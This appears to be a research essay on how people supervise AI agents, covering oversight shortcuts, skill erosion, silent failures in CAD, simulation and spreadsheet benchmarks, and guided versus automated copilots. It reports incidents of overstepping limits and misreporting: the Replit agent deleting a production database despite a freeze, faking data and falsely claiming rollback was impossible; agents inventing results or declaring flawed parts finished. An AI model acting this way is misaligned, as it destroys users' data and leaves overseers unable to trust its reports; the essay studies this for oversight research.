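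Several developers treated the plan as a record of what the agent had done. One said they only looked at the plan and didn't care what the agent did in between. This saves much reading and fits with how often Claude Code's users reject plans, but it works only as long as the agent follows the plan. Another developer had watched an agent make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and decide differently elsewhere in the same project.

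Developers often relied on passing tests instead of reading the code. One argued that if people reviewed the tests and took full responsibility for them, they could treat the code as a "complete black box". Others skimmed summaries, file names or diagrams for anything that looked odd. When the work was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent because they had little choice. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. That developer had read every line, and the lines "looked legit".

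Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. That seems right, but some of the shortcuts provide much better evidence than others. A test that a person has written or reviewed can fail when the agent's work is wrong, whereas a plan or summary comes from the agent and can contain the same mistakes as the work. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, which is reasonable only if the two don't tend to make the same mistakes.

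The developers also adjusted their checking to the job. One read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that depended on someone knowing exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all were fairly experienced with agents. They mostly gave agents small tasks, which are easier to leave unwatched. An accountant who has an agent close a whole month's books has more errors to miss and probably less practice at spotting them.

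In a larger survey, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026, *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*) asked 119 software practitioners in 17 countries about their habits. Most said they wouldn't be comfortable using a model's code in a live product without human review. Yet about half said they often turned to a model before documentation or colleagues, and a clear majority said they frequently ignored coworkers or meetings and trusted a model to complete their work. Senior staff were less likely to turn to a model first.

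The survey was exploratory, so its proportions may not hold for developers in general. It also doesn't show what respondents meant by "review". In the interviews, people used the word for everything from reading each line to glancing at a list of passed tests, so a developer could honestly say that they review all AI code and still miss what the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed. The preference for asking a model first may also matter. A colleague who hears about a problem can say that the whole approach is wrong, and someone who asks only the model loses that check without noticing. However, 35 of the 119 said that losing access to these tools would make little or no difference to their work.

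### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising AI wears away the abilities that supervision requires. This is a stronger claim than that people check too little.

One argument is that supervising an agent requires attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task. Agents overload users' attention with a fast stream of actions and requests, so users fall back on quick habits. Users also do less of the work themselves, so their judgement and knowledge fade, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. As a result, users catch fewer errors. If developers train later models on users' approvals, they may reward agents for whatever tired users let through, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

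The claim about attention has the most direct support. It fits the simulator experiments, and Anthropic's testers did badly at this same task, apparently worse as they saw more prompts. But this decline occurs within one session. A person who has stopped reading prompts by the afternoon may read them again the next morning, so fatigue doesn't show that anyone has lost an ability.

The evidence that judgement fades is much less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite two studies, neither of which was about supervising an agent. One is the Polish colonoscopy study, which doesn't prove deskilling. The other recorded brain activity and found weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that may mean only that they were doing less of the writing at the time.

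As evidence that people's oversight gets worse, they cite the shortcuts that Dhanorkar and colleagues described. (Passi worked on both papers.) Interviews at a single point in time can't show a decline, though, and the developers may have used these shortcuts from their first day with an agent. Balepur and colleagues' experiment comes closer because it linked poorer understanding of code to poorer later work on it, but extending a program is different from noticing an agent's mistakes.

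Mitchell and colleagues raise the last step, in which approvals make later models worse, as a possibility, but they have not observed it. They do show why it might happen. People prefer and trust chatbots that flatter them, and agents sometimes conceal their failures by making up files or results. A company that counted every approval as a success would have no way to tell careful approvals from approvals given out of fatigue.

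They also give little weight to what supervisors learn. One developer interviewed described a growing sense of what the agent nearly always gets right and what it gets wrong. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often, perhaps for the same reason. A person could lose some skill at writing formulas while getting better at guessing which of an agent's formulas to distrust. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to give the same people flawed work from an agent in their first week and again a year later, and compare them with colleagues who had kept working by hand.

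Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, and that following a long plan as it unfolds is far more demanding. This is a good reason to expect adapting to be harder, but some adaptation may already be happening when people stop reading individual commands and argue about the plan instead.

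Another objection is that better models will need less supervision. The researchers reply that nobody has yet built models that need none, and that safety rules still require people to oversee them. But the objection has some force if a model makes errors so rarely that missing most of them does less harm than before. The researchers also propose remedies for developers and employers, from rest breaks to planted errors.

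### When it makes sense not to check

Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in a large workbook and gets 2% of them wrong. The user checks a random half of the actions and catches 80% of the errors among them. A better model then gets only 0.4% wrong, and the user, who now rarely finds an error, checks just 5%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is what we would expect from the research on complacency.

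| | First model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions out of 500 | 10 | 2 |
| Actions the user checks | 250 | 25 |
| Errors caught | 4 | 0.08 |
| Errors that pass | 6 | 1.92 |

The number of errors that get past the user is the number of actions times the error rate times the share of errors the user misses. The share the user catches is the proportion of actions checked times 80%, so it falls from 40% to 4%. Fewer than a third as many errors get through, and the user makes 225 fewer checks, even though supervision has nearly collapsed when measured by the share of errors caught.

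Over the same 500 actions, total harm would rise only if each missed error did more than about three times as much harm as before (6 divided by 1.92 is 3.125). This could well happen, since people give better models more important work, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot later. Giving the model more work would also increase total harm. If the user gave the better model about 1,560 actions instead of 500, the user would again miss six errors.

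The user could also have kept checking half of the actions. With the better model, 1.2 errors would pass instead of 1.92, so the 225 extra checks would catch 0.72 errors, or one for every 312 checks. If a check takes a minute, preventing one error takes more than five hours, compared with about one hour with the first model. Whether five hours is worthwhile depends on the error. It is too long for a cell in the wrong colour, but very little for a wrong dimension in a part that is about to go into production.

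Onnasch and colleagues' results suggest a danger that an average like this doesn't show. Suppose the better model is given an unfamiliar kind of workbook and its error rate goes back up to 2%. A user who still checked half of the actions would let through 6 of the 10 errors on average, while a user who checked 5% would let through 9.6. The second user would also be slow to notice the change, because 25 checks would find less than half an error on average.

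Checking actions at random is also a poor use of time, since people can look first at those that would do the most damage. In Anthropic's sample of agents' actions, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a job of 500 actions would include four irreversible ones. Approving the other 496 unchecked may be sensible if the user can undo them and is likely to notice a problem in time. For high-stakes changes, Anthropic recommends that people review the actions themselves.

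The user still has to know which four to look at. Sometimes this is obvious from the action, as with an email or a payment. But in the Blender script that simplified a distant building, only someone who knows about modifiers would pick out the line that applies one.

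## How unchecked actions cause damage

A loud failure produces an obvious sign of trouble, such as a crash, an error message or missing data. If an agent deletes the database behind a website, the site stops working and people notice within minutes. In a silent failure, the result looks right but isn't, like a bracket with a hole in the wrong place. An artist may not learn that an agent applied a modifier until a month later, when the building needs more detail.

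Whether a mistake is obvious can depend on its size. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulation of moving atoms, which advances in steps of time. The user asks for steps of 2 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). If the agent uses 1 femtosecond, the simulation takes longer but is still valid. If it uses 10, the simulation crashes, and if it uses 3, the simulation runs to the end but gets the physics wrong.

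Anyone can notice a missing database, but only after the command has deleted it. The useful warning came earlier, in the command or in a list of what it would delete, and only someone who could read those would have understood it. A silent failure may leave no visible sign even afterwards. Someone has to think to measure the hole in a part, and a user who doesn't know how such parts go wrong has little reason to.

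An agent can also keep a visible error from reaching the user, because the user often sees only the agent's account of what the program did. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes 22 incidents in one continuously running agent system. In four of them, a model read material such as error logs or old alerts and confidently reported made-up information, in one case about software releases that didn't exist.

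### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, tried building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), a news report in the AI Incident Database, follows his posts day by day. He had a prototype within hours, and on 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. The next day he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and reports, and he then found that it had deleted his database.

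Lemkin had declared a freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent still deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It then told him that he couldn't restore the database because it had destroyed every version. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked.

Model error started this, since the agent broke a clear instruction. But the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could reach the live database while it was working on an unfinished app. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that this should never have been possible, and the company began separating development databases from live ones. With that separation in place, the same disobedience would have cost Lemkin some test data. Excessive permissions therefore look like the decisive cause. (The agent's own explanation, that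 it had "panicked" at empty query results, is text it produced afterwards and doesn't establish why it ran the command.)

An expert watching the screen could hardly have stopped a command that the agent ran without asking, but might have kept real records out of its reach. Knowledge would have helped more after the deletion because, as The Stack pointed out, Replit's quick-start documentation already explained that a rollback also reverses database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune that the same things would have happened even if he had known then what he knew now, but that he would have challenged the agent's claim about the lost data. If he had believed that claim, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

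### An expert who handed over the commands

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses in data engineering. In February 2026 he let Claude Code operate Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers and databases in the cloud. Terraform keeps a record of what it has created, called a state file, and relies on it to decide what to add or remove. Grigorev described what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on his newsletter alexeyondata:

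1. He wanted a new website to share the course platform's Terraform setup, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised keeping them separate, and he overruled it.
2. He was using a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one. With no record of the existing servers, Terraform began to create everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list and stopped it, but some duplicates already existed.
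3. He told Claude to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile fetched an archive containing the old state file.
4. Claude unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the one describing the live platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. Claude proposed running "terraform destroy", which deletes everything in the state file. Grigorev thought the file listed only duplicates, so he let the command run.

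It deleted the live platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the database, found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

The database was lost because the live state file arrived in the folder before the destroy command ran, and nobody checked what the file now contained. Terraform normally lists what it is about to delete and waits for the user to type "yes", but according to Grigorev's timeline the destroy command ran with automatic approval. Fortune (2026) named a small setup mistake on the new laptop as the root cause, but that mistake alone only produced duplicates.

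Lack of knowledge explains little of this. Grigorev teaches Terraform, and he said in an interview (Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*) that he would not have made this mistake by hand, because he knows exactly what the destroy command does. He did not know that deleting this kind of database at Amazon also deletes its backups. Knowing that would have made the recovery easier but would not have prevented the deletion.

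Permissions mattered more, since Grigorev was running Claude Code with its permission checks off and it could reach the live system. But turning the checks on might not have prevented the damage, because he saw the proposal to run the destroy command and agreed with it. He had missed the previous step, which was what made the command dangerous. An expert who read the list of planned deletions would almost certainly have stopped the command, but Grigorev, who was an expert, didn't read the list. He blames himself for treating these commands as something he could delegate.

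### A wrong number that survived thirteen prompts

*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes a case in which permissions played no part. A researcher trained in electrical engineering, with no courses in fluid mechanics, used GPT and Claude to simulate a furnace that grows graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The researcher was also new to the simulator, an open-source program called MOOSE. They built the model in six stages, with a check at the end of each.

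In the third stage, GPT set the speed of the gas entering the furnace at 14.6 metres per second, when it should have been 3.45. The check for that stage used the ratio of the speed in the middle of the tube to the speed at the inlet. That ratio can be right whatever the inlet speed is, so the model passed, and the wrong number stayed for another thirteen prompts. Anyone with the flow rate, temperature, pressure and width of the tube could have calculated the correct speed in a few lines, without knowing MOOSE.

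A later error was harder to find. In Claude's version of the surface chemistry, graphene covered the copper about 200 times too fast. When the researcher questioned this, Claude gave a physical argument for the fast growth, and then a more detailed version of the same argument. The researcher eventually checked the equations by hand and found several mistakes, including an inverted formula for gas density.

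The models made these errors, and the errors persisted because of a lack of specialist knowledge. A specialist would probably have questioned the growth rate sooner and been harder to reassure. But even a specialist might not have found every error by looking at the plots. In another faulty version, methane seemed to run low near the copper, as it would in a real reaction, but a wrong transport equation caused this.

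### Measuring results that only look right

Researchers need an exact standard to count an agent's silent failures. CAD provides one because software can measure a finished part. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) had four models build 13 simple mechanical parts, such as flanges and brackets, three times each. When the models wrote the code in one go, they declared the part finished in 98% of attempts. Of the 120 finished parts that were valid solids, 22 (18%) had at least one wrong feature. One was a plate 8 millimetres thick whose four holes were only 5 millimetres deep.

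The researchers then gave the model measurements of each part and didn't let it declare success until it had received the measurements for its final version. The share of wrong parts fell to 4% (5 of 126). Providing measurements without that rule helped less, although the difference in silent failures narrowly missed statistical significance.

Halving the permitted tolerances changed none of the verdicts, so these were not trivial errors. A machinist with a calliper would catch many of them, but Rodrigues and colleagues point out that some workshops inspect parts against the CAD model itself, and a part that matches a wrong model will pass. The percentages depend heavily on the choice of tasks. One bracket, whose description could be read two ways, accounted for 13 of the 31 silent failures across all the set-ups, though the benefit of measuring remained when the researchers excluded it.

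Results for simulations are similar. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) asked models to write simulations of mechanical systems, such as a Newton's cradle, and compared them with experts' versions. Each model was given 1,000 tasks and could not test its work. The table shows the percentage of tasks with each outcome, calculated from the published success rates. Open-weight models are ones anyone can download.

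| Outcome | Eight of the best open-weight models | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation didn't run to the end | 9.9 | 0.3 |
| Ran, but the motion was wrong | 12.6 | 3.6 |
| Motion was right, but another check failed | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Passed every check | 73.0 | 91.4 |

Some failures in the third row may be harmless, because two different descriptions of a machine can be equivalent. Even without those failures, wrong motion was only slightly more common than a failed run for the open-weight models, but twelve times as common for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 made far fewer mistakes overall, but someone who checked only that the simulation ran would have missed nearly all of them.

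Park and colleagues found much the same when a single GPT-5 agent calculated how fast lithium ions move through a battery fluid. Of 30 runs, 17 passed, one failed loudly and 12 failed silently. A team of specialised agents, with other models reviewing their steps, had four silent failures in 30 runs and no loud ones. In one of the four, the simulation was too short to give a reliable value, but the agent reported the value without comment. In three other runs with the same problem, the researchers counted the error as benign because the agent warned the user and recommended a longer simulation.

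Agents sometimes notice evidence that their work is wrong and deliver it anyway. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026), agents fitted models of physical systems to data. Some misjudged how well the model matched the data, but at least as many judged the match correctly and still delivered a faulty model. One agent in the CAD tests noted in its final reply that a hole was half the required length, yet declared the part done. A user who read that reply and knew what the hole was for could have caught the mistake without opening the CAD program.

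A few wrong cells in a spreadsheet can be hard to spot among hundreds of correct ones. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on financial models that needed changes to more than 1,100 cells on average. It got about 90% of those cells right, but only 34% of the workbooks were entirely correct. When asked to find and repair errors that experts had planted, it fully corrected just 12%. *MBABench* (2026), whose tests include the newer, stronger models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, describes a subtler fault. Some agents calculated values elsewhere and pasted them in where a formula belonged, so the numbers were typically correct but wouldn't update when the inputs changed.

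### The same failures before language models

People trusted spreadsheets that contained errors long before agents could write them. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) classifies 121 publicly reported disasters from 1995 to 2026 and attributes 71 of them to ordinary mistakes in formulas, data entry or data handling.

In 2012, JPMorgan's risk model for the trades behind the "London Whale" scandal divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate goes from 4 to 6, the change of 2 is 40% of the average but only 20% of the sum, so the formula made the market look half as volatile as it was. Nothing on the screen would have looked odd, because 20% is a believable figure. The bank's own inquiry found that people had approved the model under pressure and maintained it by copying and pasting.

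At a children's hospital in Edinburgh, an error in a design spreadsheet for the ventilation went unnoticed until the building was complete. Officials judged the hospital unsafe to open, and fixing the problem cost £16 million. Professionals were responsible for both spreadsheets, and neither case involved a language model. They could have used their expertise to find the mistakes, but only if somebody had gone back to check the formula or the specification.

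### What case reports cannot show

Thorne and Collins warn that their collection leaves out quiet errors, near misses and disasters that nobody traced to a spreadsheet. Reports about agents have the same gap. A silent failure can be reported only after somebody finds it, so published cases probably make obvious failures look more typical than they are. Lemkin and Grigorev both had an audience and chose to share what had gone wrong. Nobody knows how many people gave an agent similar access that month and lost nothing, or lost something and didn't report it. Both cases also involve databases behind web apps, which are easier to destroy with one command than a drawing or a budget.

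The cases also don't show how often people make the same mistakes unaided. Grigorev's belief that he would have avoided the deletion by hand is plausible, but nobody can test it. In spreadsheets, earlier studies summarised by Thorne and Collins found that people made errors in about 1 to 5% of formula cells. Even at 1%, a workbook with 100 such cells has a 63% chance of containing at least one error, if the errors are independent. These rates can't be fairly compared with the 10% of cells that Opus 4.6 got wrong, because the people and the model were doing different work.

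The CAD and simulation studies count failures properly, but they tested only models, not engineers doing the same tasks. Gerstmayr and colleagues offer one hint about human error. When they examined the best model's failures, they found their own mistakes in the task descriptions and reference solutions. On the simpler tasks, they had made roughly as many mistakes as the model. The researchers were specialists preparing a test for publication, so they had more reason to check their work than most people do. However, these are counts rather than rates, and the researchers found their mistakes partly because the model's answers disagreed with theirs.

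## Interfaces that help the user do the work

Assistive interfaces preserve the user's chance to catch mistakes, because the model helps find the steps but the user still carries them out. For example, an engineer who had to type in the depth of the holes in an 8-millimetre plate would probably notice that 5 millimetres isn't enough to go through.

Around the time ChatGPT was released, Arner (2023) suggested in *LLM Powered Assistants for Complex Interfaces* that programs like Blender and AutoCAD could guide people through a task by highlighting the right controls in order and explaining them. Arner conceded that this sounded like Clippy, the paperclip that used to offer help in Microsoft Word.

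### From a question to the next click

An assistant that tells users where to click needs information about their goal, what is on their screen and how the program works. AskEase, the assistant for blind computer users in *From Struggle to Success*, collects this information when the user asks a question. It takes a screenshot and draws a red border around the control that has keyboard focus. It also reads the program's name and version, because shortcuts can differ between versions.

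AskEase then searches the program's documentation, because a language model's knowledge of the menus may be incomplete or out of date. The researchers split the help pages for 14 applications into short passages and had a model reword each one five times, so that people could find a passage without knowing the official term. AskEase turns the question and the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picks the passages closest to the question. The language model uses those passages and the screenshot to write numbered steps.

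In one of the paper's scenarios, a blind student wants page numbers at the bottom left of a Word document. She follows the steps to a list of formats, but her screen reader reads out only "page number 1", "page number 2" and "page number 3". When she asks for help with this step, AskEase also gives the model a record of her keystrokes and the screen reader's output, and the model's reply identifies the left-aligned option.

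The guided copilot that Khurana and colleagues built for Google Sheets and Figma adds pictures and buttons to the steps that a model writes. For each step, the system searches for an image of the menu or icon mentioned and for a script that could do the step automatically. The researchers prepared scripts for 25 repetitive operations in each program, such as sorting data. Someone who wants to sort a table sees where the command is and can either use it or press a button to run the script. Before the script runs, they can correct the details that the model took from their request, such as which column to sort by.

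Guidance can also take the form of a new panel inside the program. *TaskLens* (Liu and Sra, 2025) used GPT-4o to generate such panels for Blender. One was for UV unwrapping, in which an artist cuts the surface of a 3D object and unfolds it flat so that a picture will fit onto it. The commands for this are normally spread over several menus, shortcuts and a separate editor. The panel groups them into marking the cuts, unfolding the surface and checking the result. Pointing at a button brings up an explanation of the concept. The button's label gives the command's normal location and shortcut, so that users can eventually work without the panel.

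### Two copilots in Google Sheets and Figma

Khurana and colleagues compared their guided copilot with a fully automated one in an experiment with 20 people. Nine of them often used spreadsheets, and none had used Figma, a program for designing web pages and app screens. Everyone did two tasks with each copilot, in random order, during a session of about an hour.

One spreadsheet task was to find the five best-selling products and chart their sales by region in pink. The other was to colour quantities above 40 and use a lookup formula to fetch product names from another sheet. In Figma, people built a web page with a login form and a product page, or an interactive project timeline. The researchers listed the steps each task required. They measured completion by how many steps a person finished, and accuracy by how correctly the person used the program's features in the part they finished.

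| | Automated copilot | Guided copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Sheets: average completion, % | 35.0 | 88.5 |
| Sheets: average accuracy, % | 12.0 | 82.0 |
| Sheets: people who finished | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Figma: average completion, % | 20.0 | 55.0 |
| Figma: average accuracy, % | 5.0 | 40.0 |
| Figma: people who finished | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Trial-and-error attempts, both programs | 192 | 89 |

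Most people also felt more in control with the guided copilot (18 of 20 in Sheets and 16 in Figma). One said the automated copilot seemed to have "a mind of its own". Nine people said the detailed instructions helped them verify what the automation had done, which is the ability users most need to keep when a model controls the software directly.

Sixteen of the 20 participants said the guided copilot was better for learning the steps. Eleven felt dependent on the automated one and doubted that they could do similar tasks alone. In a later task, the researchers saw about half of the participants reuse what they had learned about Figma from the guided copilot. One person who had started with the automated copilot kept copying the task description into the chat.

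Six people, mostly men who worked in computer science, preferred full automation. They wanted to save time and were comfortable fixing whatever the copilot produced. One said, "I don't care about how to make shapes in Figma," and treated the result as a template to improve. A participant over 55 preferred full automation because they had little patience for experimenting by hand.

Technical skill didn't always help, though. Another computer science professional asked the automated copilot for a simple login page, but it kept adding things, and they couldn't change other things. They gave up on it and finished the task with the guided copilot.

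Five participants also struggled to follow the suggested steps in the guidance, and one couldn't find the lookup function in Sheets and wanted the copilot to highlight it on the page. Khurana and colleagues therefore tested two improvements with ten people in the web version of Photoshop, asking them to add a moon and its reflection to a scene. One feature played short clips inside the program showing the next control to use. The other skipped instructions for steps the user had already done.

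All ten users found the clips helpful. The four experienced Photoshop users liked skipping steps, and novices liked having confirmation that they had finished one. But a researcher, not software, watched the screen, chose what to show next and carried out any step that a user wanted automated. The follow-up therefore shows that people like guidance from someone who can see what they are doing, but it did not test whether a model could do the researcher's job. *GUIDE* (2026) is a benchmark for this, and uses screen recordings to test whether models can tell what a user is trying to do and decide whether and how to help.

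### What a better agent would change

The automated copilot in the experiment was far weaker than a current agent. It used GPT-4 to work out what the user wanted, then looked for a matching function among those the researchers had written. If a request combined several operations, as the tasks in the study did, the copilot might find no match and show an error message, or apply the right function to the wrong cells. The researchers wanted it to fail occasionally, like the commercial copilots of the time, but nobody could finish any of the tasks with it. The experiment therefore compares guidance with poor automation.

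The two copilots also searched the documentation differently, and according to the paper, the automated copilot used GPT-4 while the guided one used the newer GPT-4o. The guided copilot combined written steps, pictures, optional automation and editable details, and Khurana and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test these separately. The scoring may also have favoured guidance, because the expected steps for the Figma page included drawing input fields with the Rectangle tool, which a user doesn't need to do if an agent builds the page with a script.

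The figures for trial and error show how much depended on the automation's mistakes. About 75% of the 192 attempts with the automated copilot involved undoing something it had done wrong, which is 144 attempts and leaves 48. With the guided copilot, only 15% of the 89 attempts went on correcting the automation, or about 13, which leaves 76. Most of those were refinements such as resizing a shape. So if the automation had made no mistakes, people might have needed fewer attempts with the automated copilot than with the guided one. (This is only a rough estimate, because people would also have worked differently with a copilot they could rely on.)

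An agent that finishes the task may therefore remove the advantage in completion, accuracy and trial and error. It may also remove much of the advantage in perceived productivity, since people complained mainly about losing time to unwanted or irrelevant output.

The preference for control is more likely to last, at least in work where people decide what they want by trying things. *Malleable software in the age of LLMs* (Litt, 2023) discusses a demonstration in which ChatGPT cut the first five seconds from a video. On a phone, a person can drag the edge of the clip and watch the picture change, which is much easier than typing a request to cut 4.8 seconds instead. A better model doesn't remove this difference, because the user still has to describe the adjustment and wait for the result.

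There is some experimental support for this. In *InstructMesh* (2026), 12 people with no experience of 3D modelling each repaired six flawed models by describing the change in words and six with sliders. Both methods showed a preview before making the change. People found words easier and less effort, but rated sliders higher for accuracy and control. These are opinions from a small group, but people liked using this language interface, unlike Khurana and colleagues' automated copilot.

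A better agent could change the results on learning in either direction. People who spend half an hour undoing a copilot's mistakes have little chance to learn how to make a chart, so a better agent might narrow the gap by leaving them time to study the result. But undoing and debugging also made people use the program themselves, and with a capable agent they might do nothing in it at all. Khurana and colleagues can't distinguish these possibilities because they asked people what they thought they had learned and never tested them without a copilot.

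The six people who wanted the result would presumably be even happier with a better agent, and others might choose one too. The students in Balepur and colleagues' programming experiment preferred the agent even though they understood less of their own code. People who told Khurana and colleagues that they wanted to learn may have meant it, but they said so after using automation that didn't work.

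### Guidance in current products

Microsoft's Copilot Vision shows users what to do but doesn't click, type or scroll for them, according to Microsoft's support page. Microsoft's *Copilot Vision on Windows with Highlights now available in US* (2025) describes an assistant that can see the user's screen and talk about it. When the user says "show me how", it highlights where to click in the program they are using. Thurrott's *Copilot Vision in Windows 11 Gets Two New Features in Insider Preview* lists suggested requests from the preview, including adding a footer in Word and turning on Night light in the Windows settings. During the preview, the feature worked with one program at a time.

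Some other assistants, like the connector for Ableton Live, work from the manual alone. Others let the user choose between getting help and having the assistant do the work. Adobe's *Image editing just got smarter with AI in Photoshop and Firefly* (2026) announced a public beta of an assistant for Photoshop on the web and on phones that can make an edit or guide the user through it. When someone asks to change a background, the assistant lists the steps and activates the right tools, and the user then does the editing or hands it over to the assistant. Adobe Research's *Do it for me, or show me how* reports that Adobe's developers had expected editing to matter most, but users in their studies also wanted to ask questions and get step-by-step answers.

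The desktop version of Photoshop followed in June 2026. Hook (2026), in *Photoshop Desktop AI Assistant (Early Beta)*, introduces it through its automatic mode, in which the user describes a result and the assistant makes a series of edits across the whole image, all of which stay editable. When an assistant offers both modes, the user has to decide, perhaps close to a deadline, whether to spend time learning a technique such as layer masks.

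None of these announcements reports what users can do afterwards. Two research systems have been evaluated more thoroughly, though neither evaluation was designed to compare guidance with an agent. In the AskEase study, 12 blind people each attempted four unfamiliar tasks in Word or Excel, two with AskEase and two with whatever help they normally used, mostly chatbots or web searches. They had 20 minutes for each pair of tasks, and on average completed 1.5 of the two with AskEase and 0.5 without it. They also reported less effort and frustration with AskEase. Ordinary chatbots had often told them to click on things they couldn't see.

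Liu and Sra tested their Blender panels on 32 beginners. Half used a panel and half used Blender's normal interface. Everyone had tutorial videos, and everyone finished. Unwrapping a cube took an average of 12.7 minutes with the panel and 15.1 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Animating a walking figure took 20.4 minutes with the panel and 25.0 without it, which was a statistically significant difference.

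The panel group relied less on the videos over time and tried tools the videos didn't cover, which suggests that guidance needn't make people passive. They also rated their learning higher. But Liu and Sra measured learning only by questionnaire and didn't test whether people could find the same commands in Blender's menus without the panel.

### The costs of guidance

The AskEase study included an unplanned comparison with direct control. One participant, a programmer, gave his two Excel tasks to a coding agent when it was his turn to use his normal tools. The agent completed both in just under eight minutes, and he never opened Excel. With AskEase, he finished only one of two similar tasks in the 20 minutes allowed.

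The agent also emptied his Excel file, and he had to make a copy by hand before he could continue. The researchers take this as a reason for users to keep learning how to intervene. It does support that, but he recovered within the eight minutes and was still far ahead. Someone without his experience might not have known what had happened to the file.

Even correct guidance takes time, because people have to read each step, find the control and use it. In a separate test of AskEase, two of the researchers tried 45 tasks with their screens off. They completed 18 after one question and another 25 after asking for further help, up to three times per task. Each answer took eight to ten seconds. This time is wasted for someone who will never need the same steps again.

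Guidance can also be wrong. AskEase gave directions to a Chrome setting through menus that didn't exist, and gave one participant an Excel formula that referred to the wrong cell. A missing menu stops the user at once, whereas a wrong formula may return a believable number. Doing the steps himself didn't protect this participant from the error, but he was looking at the cell when it appeared, noticed that the ages in his table were wrong, and asked why.

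Even with guidance, users can find it hard to ask for what they need. One participant needed to display ID numbers with seven digits, with zeros added at the front where necessary. She asked how to make them all "start with 0", and AskEase explained how to put a single zero in front of each. An agent could easily have made the same mistake. In both cases, the user needs to know enough about number formats to ask for the right one.

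The right amount of detail varies from person to person. Some people in Khurana and colleagues' experiment found the instructions too long for things they already knew, and advanced users wanted fewer steps and more automation. But one participant in the AskEase study didn't know whether to press the keys in "Alt+H, N" together or one after another. Another wanted to see every possible method, because comparing them helped him learn. An assistant can adapt to these differences only if it can tell what the user knows, and in the Photoshop follow-up the researcher had to judge that.

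Many people want an answer. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) tested a copilot that tries to improve people's judgement of online information by guiding them, and users' main complaint was that it wouldn't answer directly. Some appreciated the approach, and one said that being asked instead of told "felt like active learning". A software company can't ignore the rest, who may switch to a product that gives them the answer.

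Users can also skip the guidance without leaving the product. In Photoshop, they can ask the assistant to make the edit. In a purely instructional interface, they can click each highlighted control without reading why. Liu and Sra compare this to following a satellite navigation system, which gets drivers to their destination without teaching them the route. Someone who has added 20 footers by clicking the controls Copilot highlighted may still not know which menu contains footers. Highlighting shows users each step of the solution, whereas the hints that protected students in Bastani and colleagues' mathematics trial withheld the solution, so students had to work something out themselves.

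### An experiment with a capable agent

To find out whether guidance leaves people more capable than direct control does, researchers would need to compare guidance with a working agent and test everyone weeks later without AI. Excel would suit such a study because people improve at spreadsheet formulas with practice and the difficulty is easy to adjust, two of the reasons Liu and colleagues chose fractions for their experiments. Researchers can also plant errors in a workbook and score the answers automatically.

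The participants should be beginners who have some reason to use Excel again, such as new office staff. The researchers would randomly assign each of them to use an agent that carries out requests, an assistant that explains and highlights but leaves the work to the user, or the manual and the web without AI. The agent and the assistant should run on the same model and use the same documentation, so that they differ only in who does the work. The researchers should check beforehand that the agent completes nearly all of the tasks. They might not have to build the agent, since GitHub (2026) has released a preview in which its Copilot can click, type and drag in desktop programs.

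Time is harder to match fairly across the groups. If the agent group finishes in eight minutes and the guided group in 20, giving both the same tasks means the agent group spends less time with Excel, while giving both the same hour means it does more tasks. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which sets out a procedure for experiments of this kind, recommends either matching such things or varying them deliberately. The researchers could give half of each group a fixed set of tasks and the other half a fixed amount of time. The fixed tasks would show what people lose by delegating a given job, and the fixed time would show whether they make up for it by seeing more kinds of work.

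After several sessions spread over a month, everyone would stop using the assigned tools for Excel and take a test some weeks later. The same procedure gives 7 to 14 days as an example delay, with the caveat that a test after one week can't establish effects that last for months. It would be better to test half of each group after two weeks and the other half after eight than to test everyone twice, because the first test would be practice for the second. The researchers would also have to decide what help to allow. Excel's own help pages seem reasonable, because a real user whose agent is down would still have them.

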